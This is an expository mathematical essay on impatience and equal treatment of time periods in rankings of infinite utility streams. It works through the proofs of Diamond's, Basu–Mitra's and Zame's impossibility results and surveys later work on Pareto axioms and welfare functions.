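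The same two steps work for any pair of bounded streams. If x is better than y, we can follow the first n rewards of x with the whole of y, and then move those n rewards later. An agent that treats periods equally and is continuous in this sense therefore cannot strictly prefer any bounded stream to another. Shinotsuka proved this in *Equity, continuity, and myopia* for a somewhat less demanding kind of continuity, based on the Mackey topology described below.

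### The staircase

In the sup metric the argument fails at once, because a stream with a single 1 stays at distance 1 from the zero stream however late the 1 comes. Yaari's conflict needs streams in which one large difference can turn into many small ones. Let

x = (0 | 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 | ...),

where the bars only mark off blocks. Block n climbs from 1/n to (n − 1)/n in steps of 1/n. Let y be the same stream with its first reward raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y is better than x.

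We can rearrange y using block 4. The 1/4 at the start of the block moves to the first period, the block's other rewards each move one place earlier, and the 1 from the first period goes to the end of the block, which now reads 2/4, 3/4, 1. Compared with x, four periods are higher by 1/4 and the rest are the same. The same rotation with block n leaves n periods higher than in x by 1/n, so the rearranged stream is at a sup distance of 1/n from x.

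Continuity implies that y is better than every stream close enough to x, so y is better than its own rearrangement when n is large. But finite anonymity implies that the two are equally good, and this contradiction proves the theorem.

The proof does not use completeness. It compares y only with x and with rearrangements of y, and strong Pareto and finite anonymity already determine those comparisons. So even if an agent leaves other pairs of streams unranked, a ranking that satisfies both axioms must be discontinuous in the sup metric.

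The theorem does not by itself establish impatience, but the staircase can be used to show it when the ordering is also complete. For large n, an agent whose ordering is complete, strongly Paretian and continuous in the sup metric strictly prefers y to the rearranged stream. A series of swaps turns y into that stream. With block 4, the first period exchanges its 1 for the 3/4, then the 3/4 for the 2/4, then the 2/4 for the 1/4. Each swap moves the better of two rewards from the first period to a later one. If the agent always found the later placement at least as good, then by transitivity it would find the final stream at least as good as y, which contradicts its strict preference for y. Because its ordering is complete, it must therefore strictly prefer to have the better reward first in at least one of these swaps, which is impatience in Koopmans's sense.

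The same argument works if the blocks begin after period 1,000, or any other period, with the 0 and the 1 in that period. Such an agent therefore never becomes completely patient, because at every date there is some reward it would rather have then than later. But it need not be impatient about every pair of periods. For example, a weighted sum satisfies all three conditions if the weights are positive and have a finite total, even if the second period has more weight than the first.

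### Asking for less than strong Pareto

The conflict does not depend on strong Pareto, which Lauwers calls very demanding because it requires the agent to register an improvement in one period out of infinitely many. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in 2003 that the conflict persists with weak Pareto.

The staircase can be adapted to prove this as well. Raise every reward in block n of x by 1/(2n), and raise the first reward by 1/2. The result is

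w = (1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2, 5/6 | 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | ...),

which is better than x by weak Pareto. The raises shrink towards zero, so raising only the first k rewards of x gives a stream that is very close to w when k is large. By continuity, one of these streams, with only finitely many raises, must already be better than x. But each raise can be spread over a later block of its own, just as the raise from 0 to 1 was. For example, a raise from 1/3 to 1/2 can be spread over the rewards between 1/3 and 1/2 in a very fine block. The stream therefore has rearrangements as close to x as one likes. Continuity makes it better than some of them, and finite anonymity makes it equally good.

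Toyotaka Sakai went further and dropped Pareto. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024) describes two conditions he used instead, each of which conflicts with finite anonymity and sup continuity. The first is a preference for balance, which requires that if swapping rewards changes a stream, some mixture of the two versions is better than either. The second is *sensitivity to the present*, which requires that for every stream, some change to a finite number of opening rewards affects the stream's ranking while the later rewards stay the same.

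The staircase shows why sensitivity to the present is too strong a requirement. When a staircase follows the opening rewards, the agent can spread any finite set of changes, up or down, over later blocks, so no opening can be strictly better than another. Koopmans's sensitivity postulate avoids this problem because it requires only that the first reward matters in some cases. An agent that scores streams by their lowest reward satisfies Koopmans's postulate, since it prefers (1, 1, 1, ...) to (0, 1, 1, ...). It violates Sakai's, because any stream that ends in the staircase scores 0 whatever its opening.

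A still weaker condition, *uniform Pareto*, avoids the conflict. It requires a strict improvement only when every period gains by at least some fixed amount. An agent can satisfy it by ranking streams by their long-run average reward, when that average exists. Rearranging finitely many rewards leaves the average unchanged, and changing every reward by at most ε changes the average by at most ε. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies this rule using finite anonymity, uniform Pareto and a continuity axiom, and shows that none of them is redundant. For example, an agent that ranks streams only by their first reward satisfies the other two but not finite anonymity. The drawback of the long-run average is that x and y both average 1/2, and no gain confined to finitely many periods changes a stream's average.

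The sup-metric conflict also depends on finely divisible rewards. If rewards come only in whole units, two different streams are always at least 1 apart, so every ordering is continuous in the sup metric. Lauwers observes that a smallest unit of utility might seem natural, and that when rewards are 0, 1, 2 and so on, ranking streams by their lowest reward satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. A smallest unit does not remove the conflict in the product topology, because the proof there used only zeros and ones.

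### What each measure of closeness assumes

The more streams count as close to a given one, the stronger a continuity axiom is. Of the usual versions, continuity in the product topology is the strongest and continuity in the sup metric is the weakest. The *Mackey topology* lies between them. Given any list of positive weights that shrink to zero, however slowly, we can measure the distance between two streams as the largest weighted difference between them in any period. Streams approach a limit in the Mackey topology if they approach it under every such distance.

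Two kinds of bonus show how the three topologies differ. If an agent receives an extra 1 in every period after period n, the bonus converges to zero as n grows in the product and Mackey topologies, but in the sup metric its size is always 1. If the agent instead receives an extra 2ⁿ in every period after n, the bonus still converges to zero in the product topology, because any particular period eventually comes before the bonus starts. It does not converge to zero in the Mackey topology, because with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest weighted difference is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which grows without limit.

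Brown and Lewis used the constant bonus in 1981 to connect continuity with myopia. Suppose x is better than y, and a bonus approaches zero in the chosen topology as its starting date moves later. Then y with a late enough bonus is close to y, so an agent with continuous preferences still prefers x. Brown and Lewis call such an agent myopic. Andrade and colleagues report that they proved the Mackey topology is the finest locally convex topology (the kind economists normally use) in which every continuous preference is myopic. Assuming Mackey continuity therefore rules out any agent for whom a permanent bonus keeps its importance however late it begins.

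Economists made that assumption for reasons to do with markets. Truman Bewley used Mackey continuity in 1972 to prove that an economy with infinitely many goods has an equilibrium, with prices that add up to a finite total. Aloisio Araujo later showed that such equilibria require myopic consumers, and *Myopic topologies on general commodity spaces* (1986) extended that theorem to a wider class of economies. Even if markets cannot clear when consumers are patient, that has no bearing on whether a distant reward is worth less than a near one.

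The 2026 result on the product topology uses the growing bonus in a corresponding way. Andrade and colleagues call an agent *eventually blind* if, whenever it strictly prefers x to y, it still does after any late enough bonus is added to y, no matter how fast the bonus grows with the delay. They prove that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology in which all continuous preferences are eventually blind.

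An eventually blind agent can still give every period positive weight, as their examples show. One agent weights successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and adds them up. A bonus of 2ⁿ in every period after n then always adds exactly 1, so this agent is myopic but not eventually blind. A second agent converts each reward x into x/(1 + |x|), which is always below 1, before applying the same weights. If rewards are non-negative, the same bonus adds less than 1/2ⁿ, so this agent is eventually blind. The two agents differ in how they treat enormous rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Diamond's theorem, enormous bonuses cannot arise, and the product and Mackey topologies coincide.

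The sup metric has no such bias towards the present. Discounted sums, the long-run average and the long-run floor (the limit inferior) are all continuous in it. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* calls consumers who value only the long run *hyperopic*. Sup continuity alone therefore implies neither patience nor impatience, and Diamond's theorem also needs strong Pareto.

Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, argues that infinite streams have no natural topology and that the right choice depends on its purpose. The product topology is the most convenient for finding optimal plans, because budget sets are compact in it and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. For equal treatment, Lauwers recommends the sup topology over the product and Mackey topologies. But the staircase shows that even sup continuity is too strong for an agent that accepts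 both equal treatment and strong Pareto, so such an agent needs a measure of distance under which fewer streams count as close.

### Counting the total difference

The staircase divides a gain of 1 into n gains of 1/n. The total stays the same, but the sup metric measures only the largest gain, so the distance falls to 1/n. In 2008, Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra turned this observation into a test of metrics. The test uses the *simplex*, the set of all streams of non-negative rewards that add up to 1. If streams in the simplex can come arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0, ...) in a metric, no complete ordering that is continuous in that metric satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The test applies to a broad class of metrics that includes the usual ones.

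The sup metric fails because a stream with n rewards of 1/n is 1/n away from the zero stream, which can be made as small as we like. A metric for the product topology also fails, because a stream with a single reward of 1 gets arbitrarily close to the zero stream as that reward moves later. Svensson had used a metric that passes. It adds up the differences in all periods and caps the total at 1, so every stream in the simplex is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...). Estevan and colleagues report that, within the class Banerjee and Mitra considered, Svensson's metric gives the coarsest topology that allows all three axioms.

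We can use finite totals to build an ordering that is continuous in this metric. Two streams belong to the same family if the differences between them have a finite total. Within a family, x ranks above y if the sum of x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂ and so on is positive. This ranking gives every period equal weight and responds to every gain. It is continuous because a change with a small enough total cannot turn a positive sum negative. Comparisons between families cannot cause a jump either, since any two streams less than 1 apart belong to the same family. Completing the ordering requires ranking the families without violating Pareto, which takes a non-constructive argument like Svensson's.

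On this measure, the streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0.999, 0.999, 0.999, ...) are as far apart as any two streams can be. Continuity therefore does not force an agent to find some constant stream exactly as good as (0, 1, 1, ...), and Koopmans's derivation relied on there being such a stream.

Estevan and colleagues point out that some patient rankings are discontinuous even under a metric that passes the test. Consider an agent that compares streams by their worst reward, then by their second worst, and so on. It prefers (0.2, 0.9, 1, 1, ...) to (0.2, 0.3, 1, 1, ...), but lowering the 0.2 in the first stream even slightly, say to 0.199, reverses the preference. The total change is only 0.001, so this ranking is discontinuous in Svensson's metric too.

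Their paper offers a more general remedy. For any given ranking, they identify the smallest topology that makes it continuous and construct a matching distance, which can be different from a worse stream to a better one than in the other direction. This gets around Diamond's theorem for every ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, including the one that jumps when 0.2 becomes 0.199. But if the ranking itself determines which streams are close, its continuity is no evidence that it is well behaved. Lauwers's survey gives the extreme case, the *discrete topology*, in which no stream is close to any other and every ordering is therefore continuous.

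### Does an agent need continuity to cope with errors?

Anyone who defends sup continuity has to explain why that measure of closeness is the right one. According to Lauwers, Koopmans's reason was that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its rank. This matters in practice because agents have to estimate rewards, and a ranking that reverses under errors they can't detect is hard to use.

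An agent that can estimate each reward only to within 0.001 cannot tell the staircase x from the stream it gets by rotating the 1 in y through block 1,000. If it accepts finite anonymity and strong Pareto, it must still rank the rotated stream strictly higher. An agent that adds up rewards is right to care about the difference, because 0.001 in each of 1,000 periods is worth exactly as much as raising one reward from 0 to 1. This ranking looks like the kind of failure Koopmans wanted to exclude, but the error looks small only if one ignores how many periods it affects. Whether to ignore that is an ethical question, so Svensson's remark that continuity reflects a value judgement seems correct.

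The axiom also protects against small errors less than the argument suggests. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 overestimates every reward by 0.01. Its total error is 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible gain in the first period. With a factor of 0.99 the total error is 1, and with a factor of 0.9999 it is 100. All three agents satisfy sup continuity, but to detect a difference of a given size, the last would need the error in each estimate to be less than a ten-thousandth of that size. An agent that adds up rewards over a million periods also satisfies continuity and has a similar problem. If these agents are rational, extreme sensitivity to small persistent errors cannot be irrational in itself.

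In many decisions the errors do not matter. Streams x and y differ only in their first reward, which is 0 in x and 1 in y. However badly an agent estimates the later rewards, it makes the same mistake about both streams, so y is still better. The errors cause trouble only when they differ between the options and continue indefinitely.

The defender of continuity has a point on this. If an agent doesn't discount, and small errors about one option might persist forever, no level of precision short of perfection guarantees that it has ranked the options correctly. If one option is better than the other, some such level is always enough for a discounting agent. It may be sensible for the patient agent to leave the doubtful pairs unranked, but that does not restore sup continuity, because the staircase proof also applies to incomplete orderings.

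This is an advantage of discounting, but it concerns what an agent can know. An agent that gives late rewards less weight because it cannot estimate them well makes the same allowance for uncertainty as Sidgwick. Diamond's theorem would require it, at least sometimes, to give less weight to a late reward whose size it knows, and uncertainty gives it no reason to do that.

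## Does a real-valued welfare function exist once continuity is dropped?

Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no real-valued welfare function, continuous or not, satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Svensson's orderings show that a complete ranking can satisfy both axioms, but an agent cannot represent such a ranking by scoring each stream with a number. Basu and Mitra's theorem holds even if each period's reward can take only two values. Diamond's theorem does not cover that case, where sup continuity holds automatically.

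### The proof

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that a welfare function W satisfies both axioms. List the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, for example 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 in period n if the nth fraction on the list is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. For example:

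x(0.3) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)

y(0.3) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)

x(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...)

By strong Pareto, y(r) scores more than x(r). Now take any s greater than r. The stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, and also in infinitely many other periods, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. So y(r) can be ahead of x(s) only in the period with the extra 1. If it is, we can swap that 1 with a 0 from a period in which x(s) has a 1. In the example, swapping the first two rewards of y(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...). This stream is never ahead of x(0.45), and it is behind in period 7 and in infinitely many later periods. By finite anonymity the swap does not change the score of y(r), and by strong Pareto x(s) scores more. Therefore, whenever r < s,

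W(x(r)) < W(y(r)) < W(x(s)) < W(y(s)).

So each r has its own interval on the number line, from W(x(r)) to W(y(r)), and no two of these intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so we can choose one from each, and the chosen fractions are all different because the intervals don't overlap. Since all fractions fit on a single list, replacing each chosen fraction with its r would give a list of every real number between 0 and 1, which is impossible.

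Georg Cantor proved that no such list is possible. Given any list of infinite decimals, we can construct a new decimal that is missing from it. Its first digit is 4 if the first number on the list has 5 as its first digit, and 5 otherwise. We choose its second digit the same way, using the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one digit, so the list is incomplete and W cannot exist.

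The proof also shows that any agent that has a welfare function and satisfies strong Pareto must be impatient in Koopmans's sense about at least one pair of periods. It uses finite anonymity only to move the extra 1, and we can always move it to a later period because infinitely many are suitable. Suppose the agent is not indifferent to swaps, but never strictly prefers to have the better of two rewards first. Moving the 1 later then makes y(r) no worse, and x(s) still scores more than the result, so the same contradiction follows. The construction can begin after any date, so the agent never becomes completely patient. With Diamond's theorem, this conclusion required continuity, but here real-valued scores are enough.

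### How far must Pareto be weakened?

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, object to strong Pareto, arguing that one generation is negligible among infinitely many. They require a strict improvement only if infinitely many periods gain and none loses, but the impossibility remains. They add a 1 to x(r) in each of infinitely many periods, rather than in just one, and the fractions of these periods decrease towards r. For any s above r, only finitely many of those fractions are at or above s, so finitely many swaps are again enough. They conclude that no welfare function can represent the overtaking criterion, under which one stream is better than another if its running total is higher from some date on.

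An infinite set of periods, such as periods 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, can still be a tiny share of the future. A milder axiom could therefore depend on how the share of the first n periods that gain behaves as n grows. This share may never converge. Suppose blocks of periods end at 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on, and every second block gains. If the block ending at 120 gains, then at least 96 of the first 120 periods have gained, or 80 per cent. By period 720 the share is at most a sixth. The share keeps rising and falling, getting closer to 1 and to 0 each time. The *upper density* of the gaining periods is the highest level that the share keeps approaching, here 1, and the *lower density* is the lowest, here 0.

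*On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) uses these blocks to extend the impossibility. Its *upper asymptotic Pareto* axiom requires a strict improvement when no period loses and the periods that gain have positive upper density. In the proof, each fraction on the list determines the rewards of a whole block instead of a single period. Any infinite set of blocks has an upper density of 1, the maximum, so the impossibility holds even if the axiom covers only gains of that density.

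A welfare function becomes possible under *lower asymptotic Pareto*, which applies only when the periods with gains have positive lower density. The economist Henrik Petri proved in 2019 that an anonymous welfare function can satisfy this axiom if and only if there are finitely many reward levels. With finitely many levels, one such function scores a stream by the lowest value that its running average keeps approaching. The levels then have a smallest gap δ, so gains with a lower density of one tenth raise the score by at least δ/10. This argument fails with infinitely many levels because either some gaps are arbitrarily small or rewards are unbounded and the average may be infinite.

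*On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* shows that no welfare function exists for an infinite set of reward levels, even if the axiom applies only when the share of periods with a gain tends to 1. The following table lists all the axioms from strongest to weakest. The last column shows which sets of two or more reward levels allow a welfare function that satisfies both the axiom and finite anonymity.

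| Axiom | No period loses, and the gains cover | Permitted reward levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | at least one period | None |
| Infinite Pareto | infinitely many periods | None |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | a set of positive upper density | None |
| Lower asymptotic Pareto | a set of positive lower density | Finite sets only |
| Asymptotic density-one Pareto | a share of periods that tends to 1 | Finite sets only |
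| Almost weak Pareto | all but finitely many periods | Sets with no ordered copy of the integers |
| Weak Pareto | every period | Sets with no ordered copy of the integers |

### Why the order of the levels matters

When rewards are positive integers, the simplest welfare function satisfying weak Pareto is again the lowest reward in the stream. If x is better than y in every period, then y has a smaller reward in the period where x reaches its minimum, so y's minimum is lower too.

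If rewards can be any number in [0, 1], the agent has to score by the infimum instead, which violates weak Pareto. It ties (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, ...), although the first is better in every period. Basu and Mitra proved in 2007 that no anonymous function satisfies weak Pareto in this case.

Dubey and Mitra (2011), in *On equitable social welfare functions satisfying the Weak Pareto Axiom*, showed that an anonymous function satisfying weak Pareto exists if and only if the reward levels contain no ordered copy of the integers. Such a copy is an increasing sequence of levels with no lowest or highest member. The interval [0, 1] contains one, for example ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... The positive whole numbers don't, because every collection of them has a lowest member. The negative whole numbers don't either, and scoring each stream by its highest reward works for them.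 For sets that combine both patterns, Dubey and Mitra used a weighted average of the infimum and the supremum.

To see why a copy of the integers rules out a function, we can adapt the earlier proof. Let rewards be integers. In x(r), give the periods whose fractions are below r the rewards 1, 2, 3, ... in order, and give the remaining periods −1, −2, −3, ... in order. Let y(r) be one unit higher in every period, so that weak Pareto makes it better than x(r). With the same list of fractions as before,

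y(0.3) = (0, −1, −2, 2, −3, 3, −4, −5, −6, ...)

x(0.45) = (−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, 4, −4, −5, ...)

Moving from r = 0.3 to s = 0.45 transfers periods 2 and 7, among others, from the negative group to the positive one. Each transfer raises the rewards of later periods in both groups by one unit. After period 7 there have been two transfers, so x(0.45) is ahead of y(0.3) in every later period. It is not ahead in all of the first seven, but we can rearrange those rewards of y(0.3) so that its highest is in the same period as the highest of x(0.45), its second highest is matched with the second highest, and so on. In descending order, the rewards are 3, 2, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 for y(0.3) and 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 for x(0.45), so x(0.45) is now ahead in every period. By finite anonymity and weak Pareto, x(0.45) scores more than y(0.3). The same method works for every r < s, and it again produces more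 separate intervals than the number line can hold.

Even where the minimum rule works, it ignores many improvements. For example, it ties (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) with (1, 3, 3, 3, ...), which weak Pareto allows because the first period is the same in both. *Almost weak Pareto* rules out this tie by requiring a stream to rank strictly higher if all but finitely many periods gain and none loses. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) proved in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that this stronger axiom needs no further restriction on the reward levels.

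When rewards are positive whole numbers, their function gives a higher value to the stream with fewer 1s. If the counts are equal, it compares the 2s, then the 3s, and so on, stopping at the first reward that both streams contain infinitely often. So (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) ranks above (1, 2, 2, 2, ...), because each has one 1 but only the second has any 2s.

Dubey and Laguzzi turn these comparisons into a number by using benchmark sequences of counts that are infinite from some point on. These benchmarks can all be put on a single list. A stream scores 1/2 if it does at least as well as the first benchmark, a further 1/4 if it does at least as well as the second, and so on. Whenever one stream is strictly better than another, it matches or beats some benchmark that the other does not, so its score is higher. The function also satisfies strong anonymity and stationarity, whereas Dubey and Mitra's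 weighted average is not stationary.

A single bad period can decide how this function ranks two streams, as with the threshold-counting function that disproved the conjecture about stationarity. For example, it places (1, 1000, 1000, ...) below (2, 2, 2, ...). It also ties (1, 2, 1, 2, ...) with (1, 3, 1, 3, ...) because both contain infinitely many 1s, even though the second stream is better in half of all periods.

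Basu and Mitra also considered *weak dominance*, which requires a strict improvement when exactly one period gains and the rest stay the same. They found that an anonymous welfare function can satisfy this axiom even on [0, 1], as Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) report in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*. One way to construct such a function is to group together all streams that agree from some date on and pick a reference stream in each group. A stream's score is the sum of its differences from its reference, which involves only finitely many periods. Swapping two periods leaves the score unchanged, and any single gain raises it. But scores from different groups can't be meaningfully compared. For example, if (0, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) are both reference streams, both score 0. So a welfare function can treat periods equally and register every single-period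 gain, but problems arise when it must also respect gains in infinitely many periods.

### Aversion to inequality instead of equal treatment

The same paper, first released in June 2026, examines agents that want less inequality between periods and need not satisfy finite anonymity. It considers three axioms, each of which concerns changes to two periods that leave the worse-off period still worse off:

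- *Strong Equity* makes a stream strictly better if the worse-off period gains and the better-off one loses, however large the loss. For example, (3, 5, ...) is better than (2, 9, ...) if later rewards are the same.
- *Hammond Equity* requires only that the more equal stream be at least as good.
- The *Pigou–Dalton* principle requires a strict improvement, but only if the gain equals the loss, as when (2, 9, ...) becomes (4, 7, ...).

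In *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, Alcantud reported a "virtually universal incompatibility" between welfare functions and strict axioms of this kind. The 2026 results show that much depends on which reward levels are allowed. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a welfare function satisfying Strong Equity exists if and only if the allowed levels are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. So one exists if rewards must be fractions, but not if they can be any number in [0, 1].

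The functions that do exist may be of little use. The paper gives an explicit example for seven reward levels, numbered 1 to 7. Period n adds 1/2ⁿ to the score if its reward is 3, 4 or 5, 1/3ⁿ if it is 2 or 6, and 1/5ⁿ if it is 1 or 7. Bringing two unequal rewards closer together always raises the score, as Strong Equity requires. But (4, 4, 4, ...) scores 1 and (7, 7, 7, ...) scores only 1/4, so the function ranks a mediocre reward in every period above the best reward in every period. With eight or more levels, any function satisfying Strong Equity is non-constructive.

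If we also require efficiency, no real-valued function satisfies both Hammond Equity and strong Pareto when there are more than three reward levels. But Dubey and Laguzzi give an explicit complete ordering that satisfies both Strong Equity and strong Pareto whenever every collection of levels has a lowest member. Starting with the lowest level, their rule checks for the first period in which one stream is at or below that level and the other is above it. The stream above the level in that period is better. If there is no such period, the rule repeats the test at the next level.

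However, this ordering is not patient. It ranks (5, 1, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 5, 2, 2, ...) because the second stream has its 1 in the first period. An agent can be strongly averse to inequality between periods and still want the better reward first.

Pigou–Dalton is easier to combine with equal treatment. When rewards lie in [0, 1], some welfare functions satisfy it together with finite anonymity and weak dominance, although these are also non-constructive.

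### What does an agent lose without a welfare function?

An agent's ranking can be coherent even if no real-valued welfare function represents it. One example is the *lexicographic order* on pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, which compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. A function representing this order would need a non-overlapping interval for every r, from the score of (r, 0) to the score of (r, 1), which is impossible for the reason given in Basu and Mitra's proof. Anyone can still apply the rule to two given pairs, and an agent with a complete ordering can still find a best option in any finite set of options.

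Choosing from a larger menu is harder. Someone deciding how much to save in every future year faces infinitely many plans, and the usual method is to maximise an objective function subject to constraints. Dubey and colleagues point out that this method is no longer available, though they add that pairwise comparisons would be enough for making policy if the ranking could be put into practice. That is a substantial condition, because the complete orderings that satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto are non-constructive.

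Crespo and colleagues mention that without a welfare function, the agent also loses a measure of how much better one stream is than another. This loss seems to me smaller than it sounds, because rescaling a function that represents only a ranking can change those differences.

Differences in utility do matter when the agent faces gambles between streams. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a real-valued utility for every stream, and by Basu and Mitra's theorem such a utility cannot satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Suppose that an agent accepts both axioms, ranks all gambles completely and transitively, and does not let an outcome common to two gambles affect its choice between them. By the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, its preferences over gambles must then be discontinuous. For some streams x, y and z, with x better than y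 and y better than z, either the agent never prefers a gamble between x and z to y, however small the chance of z, or it never prefers y to such a gamble, however small the chance of x. The agent can avoid this only by giving up one of the other assumptions. Utilities that are not real numbers could represent these preferences but would not make them continuous.

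## Do complete patient orderings exist, and can one be written down?

Svensson proved in 1980 that complete orderings satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist. The proof starts with the comparisons that the two axioms together settle and extends them to a complete ordering. No such ordering is continuous in the sup metric or can be represented by a welfare function.

### Svensson's proof

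The comparisons that the axioms settle form a ranking called the *Suppes–Sen grading principle*, after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. It places x above y if we can rearrange finitely many rewards of x so that the result is at least as high as y in every period and higher in at least one. If we can turn x into y the same way, the two are equally good. For example, it places (0, 3, 1, 1, ...) above (2, 0, 1, 1, ...), because swapping the first two rewards of the first stream gives (3, 0, 1, 1, ...), which is higher in the first period and equal in the rest.

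This ranking is transitive, because we can carry out one rearrangement after another. It also never places a stream above itself, because rearranging finitely many rewards leaves their total unchanged, so the result cannot be higher than the original in one period without being lower in another.

Every ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto must agree with Suppes–Sen, but Suppes–Sen leaves many pairs of streams unranked. It doesn't compare (2, 2, 5, 5, ...) with (1, 4, 5, 5, ...), since the first stream has the higher minimum reward and the second has the larger total over the first two periods. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, observes that if we draw every reward of two streams x and y at random from [0, 1], the chance that Suppes–Sen ranks them is zero. For any one rearrangement of x, the chance that it is at least as high as y in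 each of the first n periods is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. There are only countably many finite rearrangements, so the chance that at least one of them is as high as y in every period is also zero.

To fill the gaps, Svensson used Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that any incomplete ordering can be extended to a complete one that keeps all the original rankings. If the ordering doesn't rank streams x and y against each other, we can declare x better. Transitivity then requires every stream ranked at or above x to be better than every stream ranked at or below y. These additions cannot contradict an earlier ranking, because a contradiction would mean that y was already ranked at least as good as x. We can therefore repeat the step with another unranked pair.

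This procedure would finish if there were finitely many streams, but streams, like the real numbers, cannot all be listed, so settling pairs one after another never reaches them all. The usual proof of Szpilrajn's theorem instead considers all possible extensions together and uses Zorn's lemma to obtain one to which nothing can be added. That extension must be complete, because if it left a pair unranked, it could be extended further. Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the *axiom of choice*, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function selects one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for selecting. The completed ordering satisfies both of Svensson's axioms because it keeps every Suppes–Sen ranking.

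We could just as easily have declared y better than x, so the theorem yields many orderings that disagree with one another. Some put (2, 2, 5, 5, ...) above (1, 4, 5, 5, ...) and some put it below. Alcantud's *Ordering infinite utility streams* (2012) lists this lack of uniqueness among the main criticisms of Svensson's result. Lauwers's *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2009) reports that Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura found orderings that also satisfy a version of Pigou–Dalton or of Hammond Equity. Alcantud's other criticism is that the proof does not produce an example.

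### The conjecture that no example can be given

Sometimes a proof shows that something exists, and an example is found only later. Lauwers recalls Brouwer's theorem that certain functions always leave some point fixed. A well-known proof shows that the point exists without locating it, and mathematicians later found algorithms that do. But Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe a patient ordering, one satisfying finite anonymity and even weak Pareto, without using "the axiom of choice or similar contrivances".

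Whether this is true depends on which reward levels are allowed. If rewards are positive whole numbers, the minimum rule is an explicit example, as *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) points out. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, weak Pareto requires only that (1, 1, 1, ...) rank above (0, 0, 0, ...). Zame meets that requirement by ranking (1, 1, 1, ...) first and all other streams equal. Fleurbaey and Michel, however, had in mind rewards that can take any value in an interval.

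Making the conjecture precise also requires saying what it means to do without the axiom of choice. Mathematicians usually start from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory and add some principle of choice. A weak one, *dependent choice*, permits an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the ones before. According to Zame, this is enough for almost all of formal economics and for classical analysis, including the proof that every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence.

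In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice hold and every set of real numbers is *measurable*. A measurable set has a well-defined length or, if its members are outcomes of a random process, a well-defined probability. If the existence of a patient ordering implies that a non-measurable set exists, then Solovay's model contains no such ordering, and nobody can prove from those axioms that there is one.

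### A proof with coin flips

Zame proved that patient orderings have this implication. The argument is simplest when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose an agent has a complete ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. We generate two streams, x and y, by flipping a fair coin for each period of each stream. Suppose also that the set of pairs in which x is better than y is measurable, so that x is better than y with some probability p.

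Since we generate both streams in the same way, y is better than x with the same probability p. The two events exclude each other, so p is at most 1/2.

We can now treat each period as one trial that produces a pair of rewards, one for x and one for y. Rearranging finitely many trials rearranges both streams, and by finite anonymity this does not change which stream is better. The *Hewitt–Savage zero–one law* says that if an event depends on independent trials of the same kind, and no finite rearrangement of the trials affects it, then its probability is either 0 or 1. This is because, for large enough n, we can predict the event almost perfectly from the first n trials. Swapping those trials with the next n does not affect the event, so the same method applied to trials n + 1 to 2n also predicts it almost perfectly. The two predictions are independent but nearly always agree, which is possible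 only if the event is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

Because p is at most 1/2, it must be 0. The agent therefore finds x and y equally good with probability 1.

Next, we change the first reward of x from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and call the result x′. This is still a sequence of fair coin flips independent of y, so x′ is also as good as y with probability 1. By transitivity, x and x′ are equally good with probability 1. But they differ only in the first period, so by strong Pareto one of them is always strictly better. This contradiction shows that the set of pairs in which x is better than y is not measurable. We can turn this set into a set of real numbers by interleaving the entries of x and y and reading them as the binary digits of a single number.

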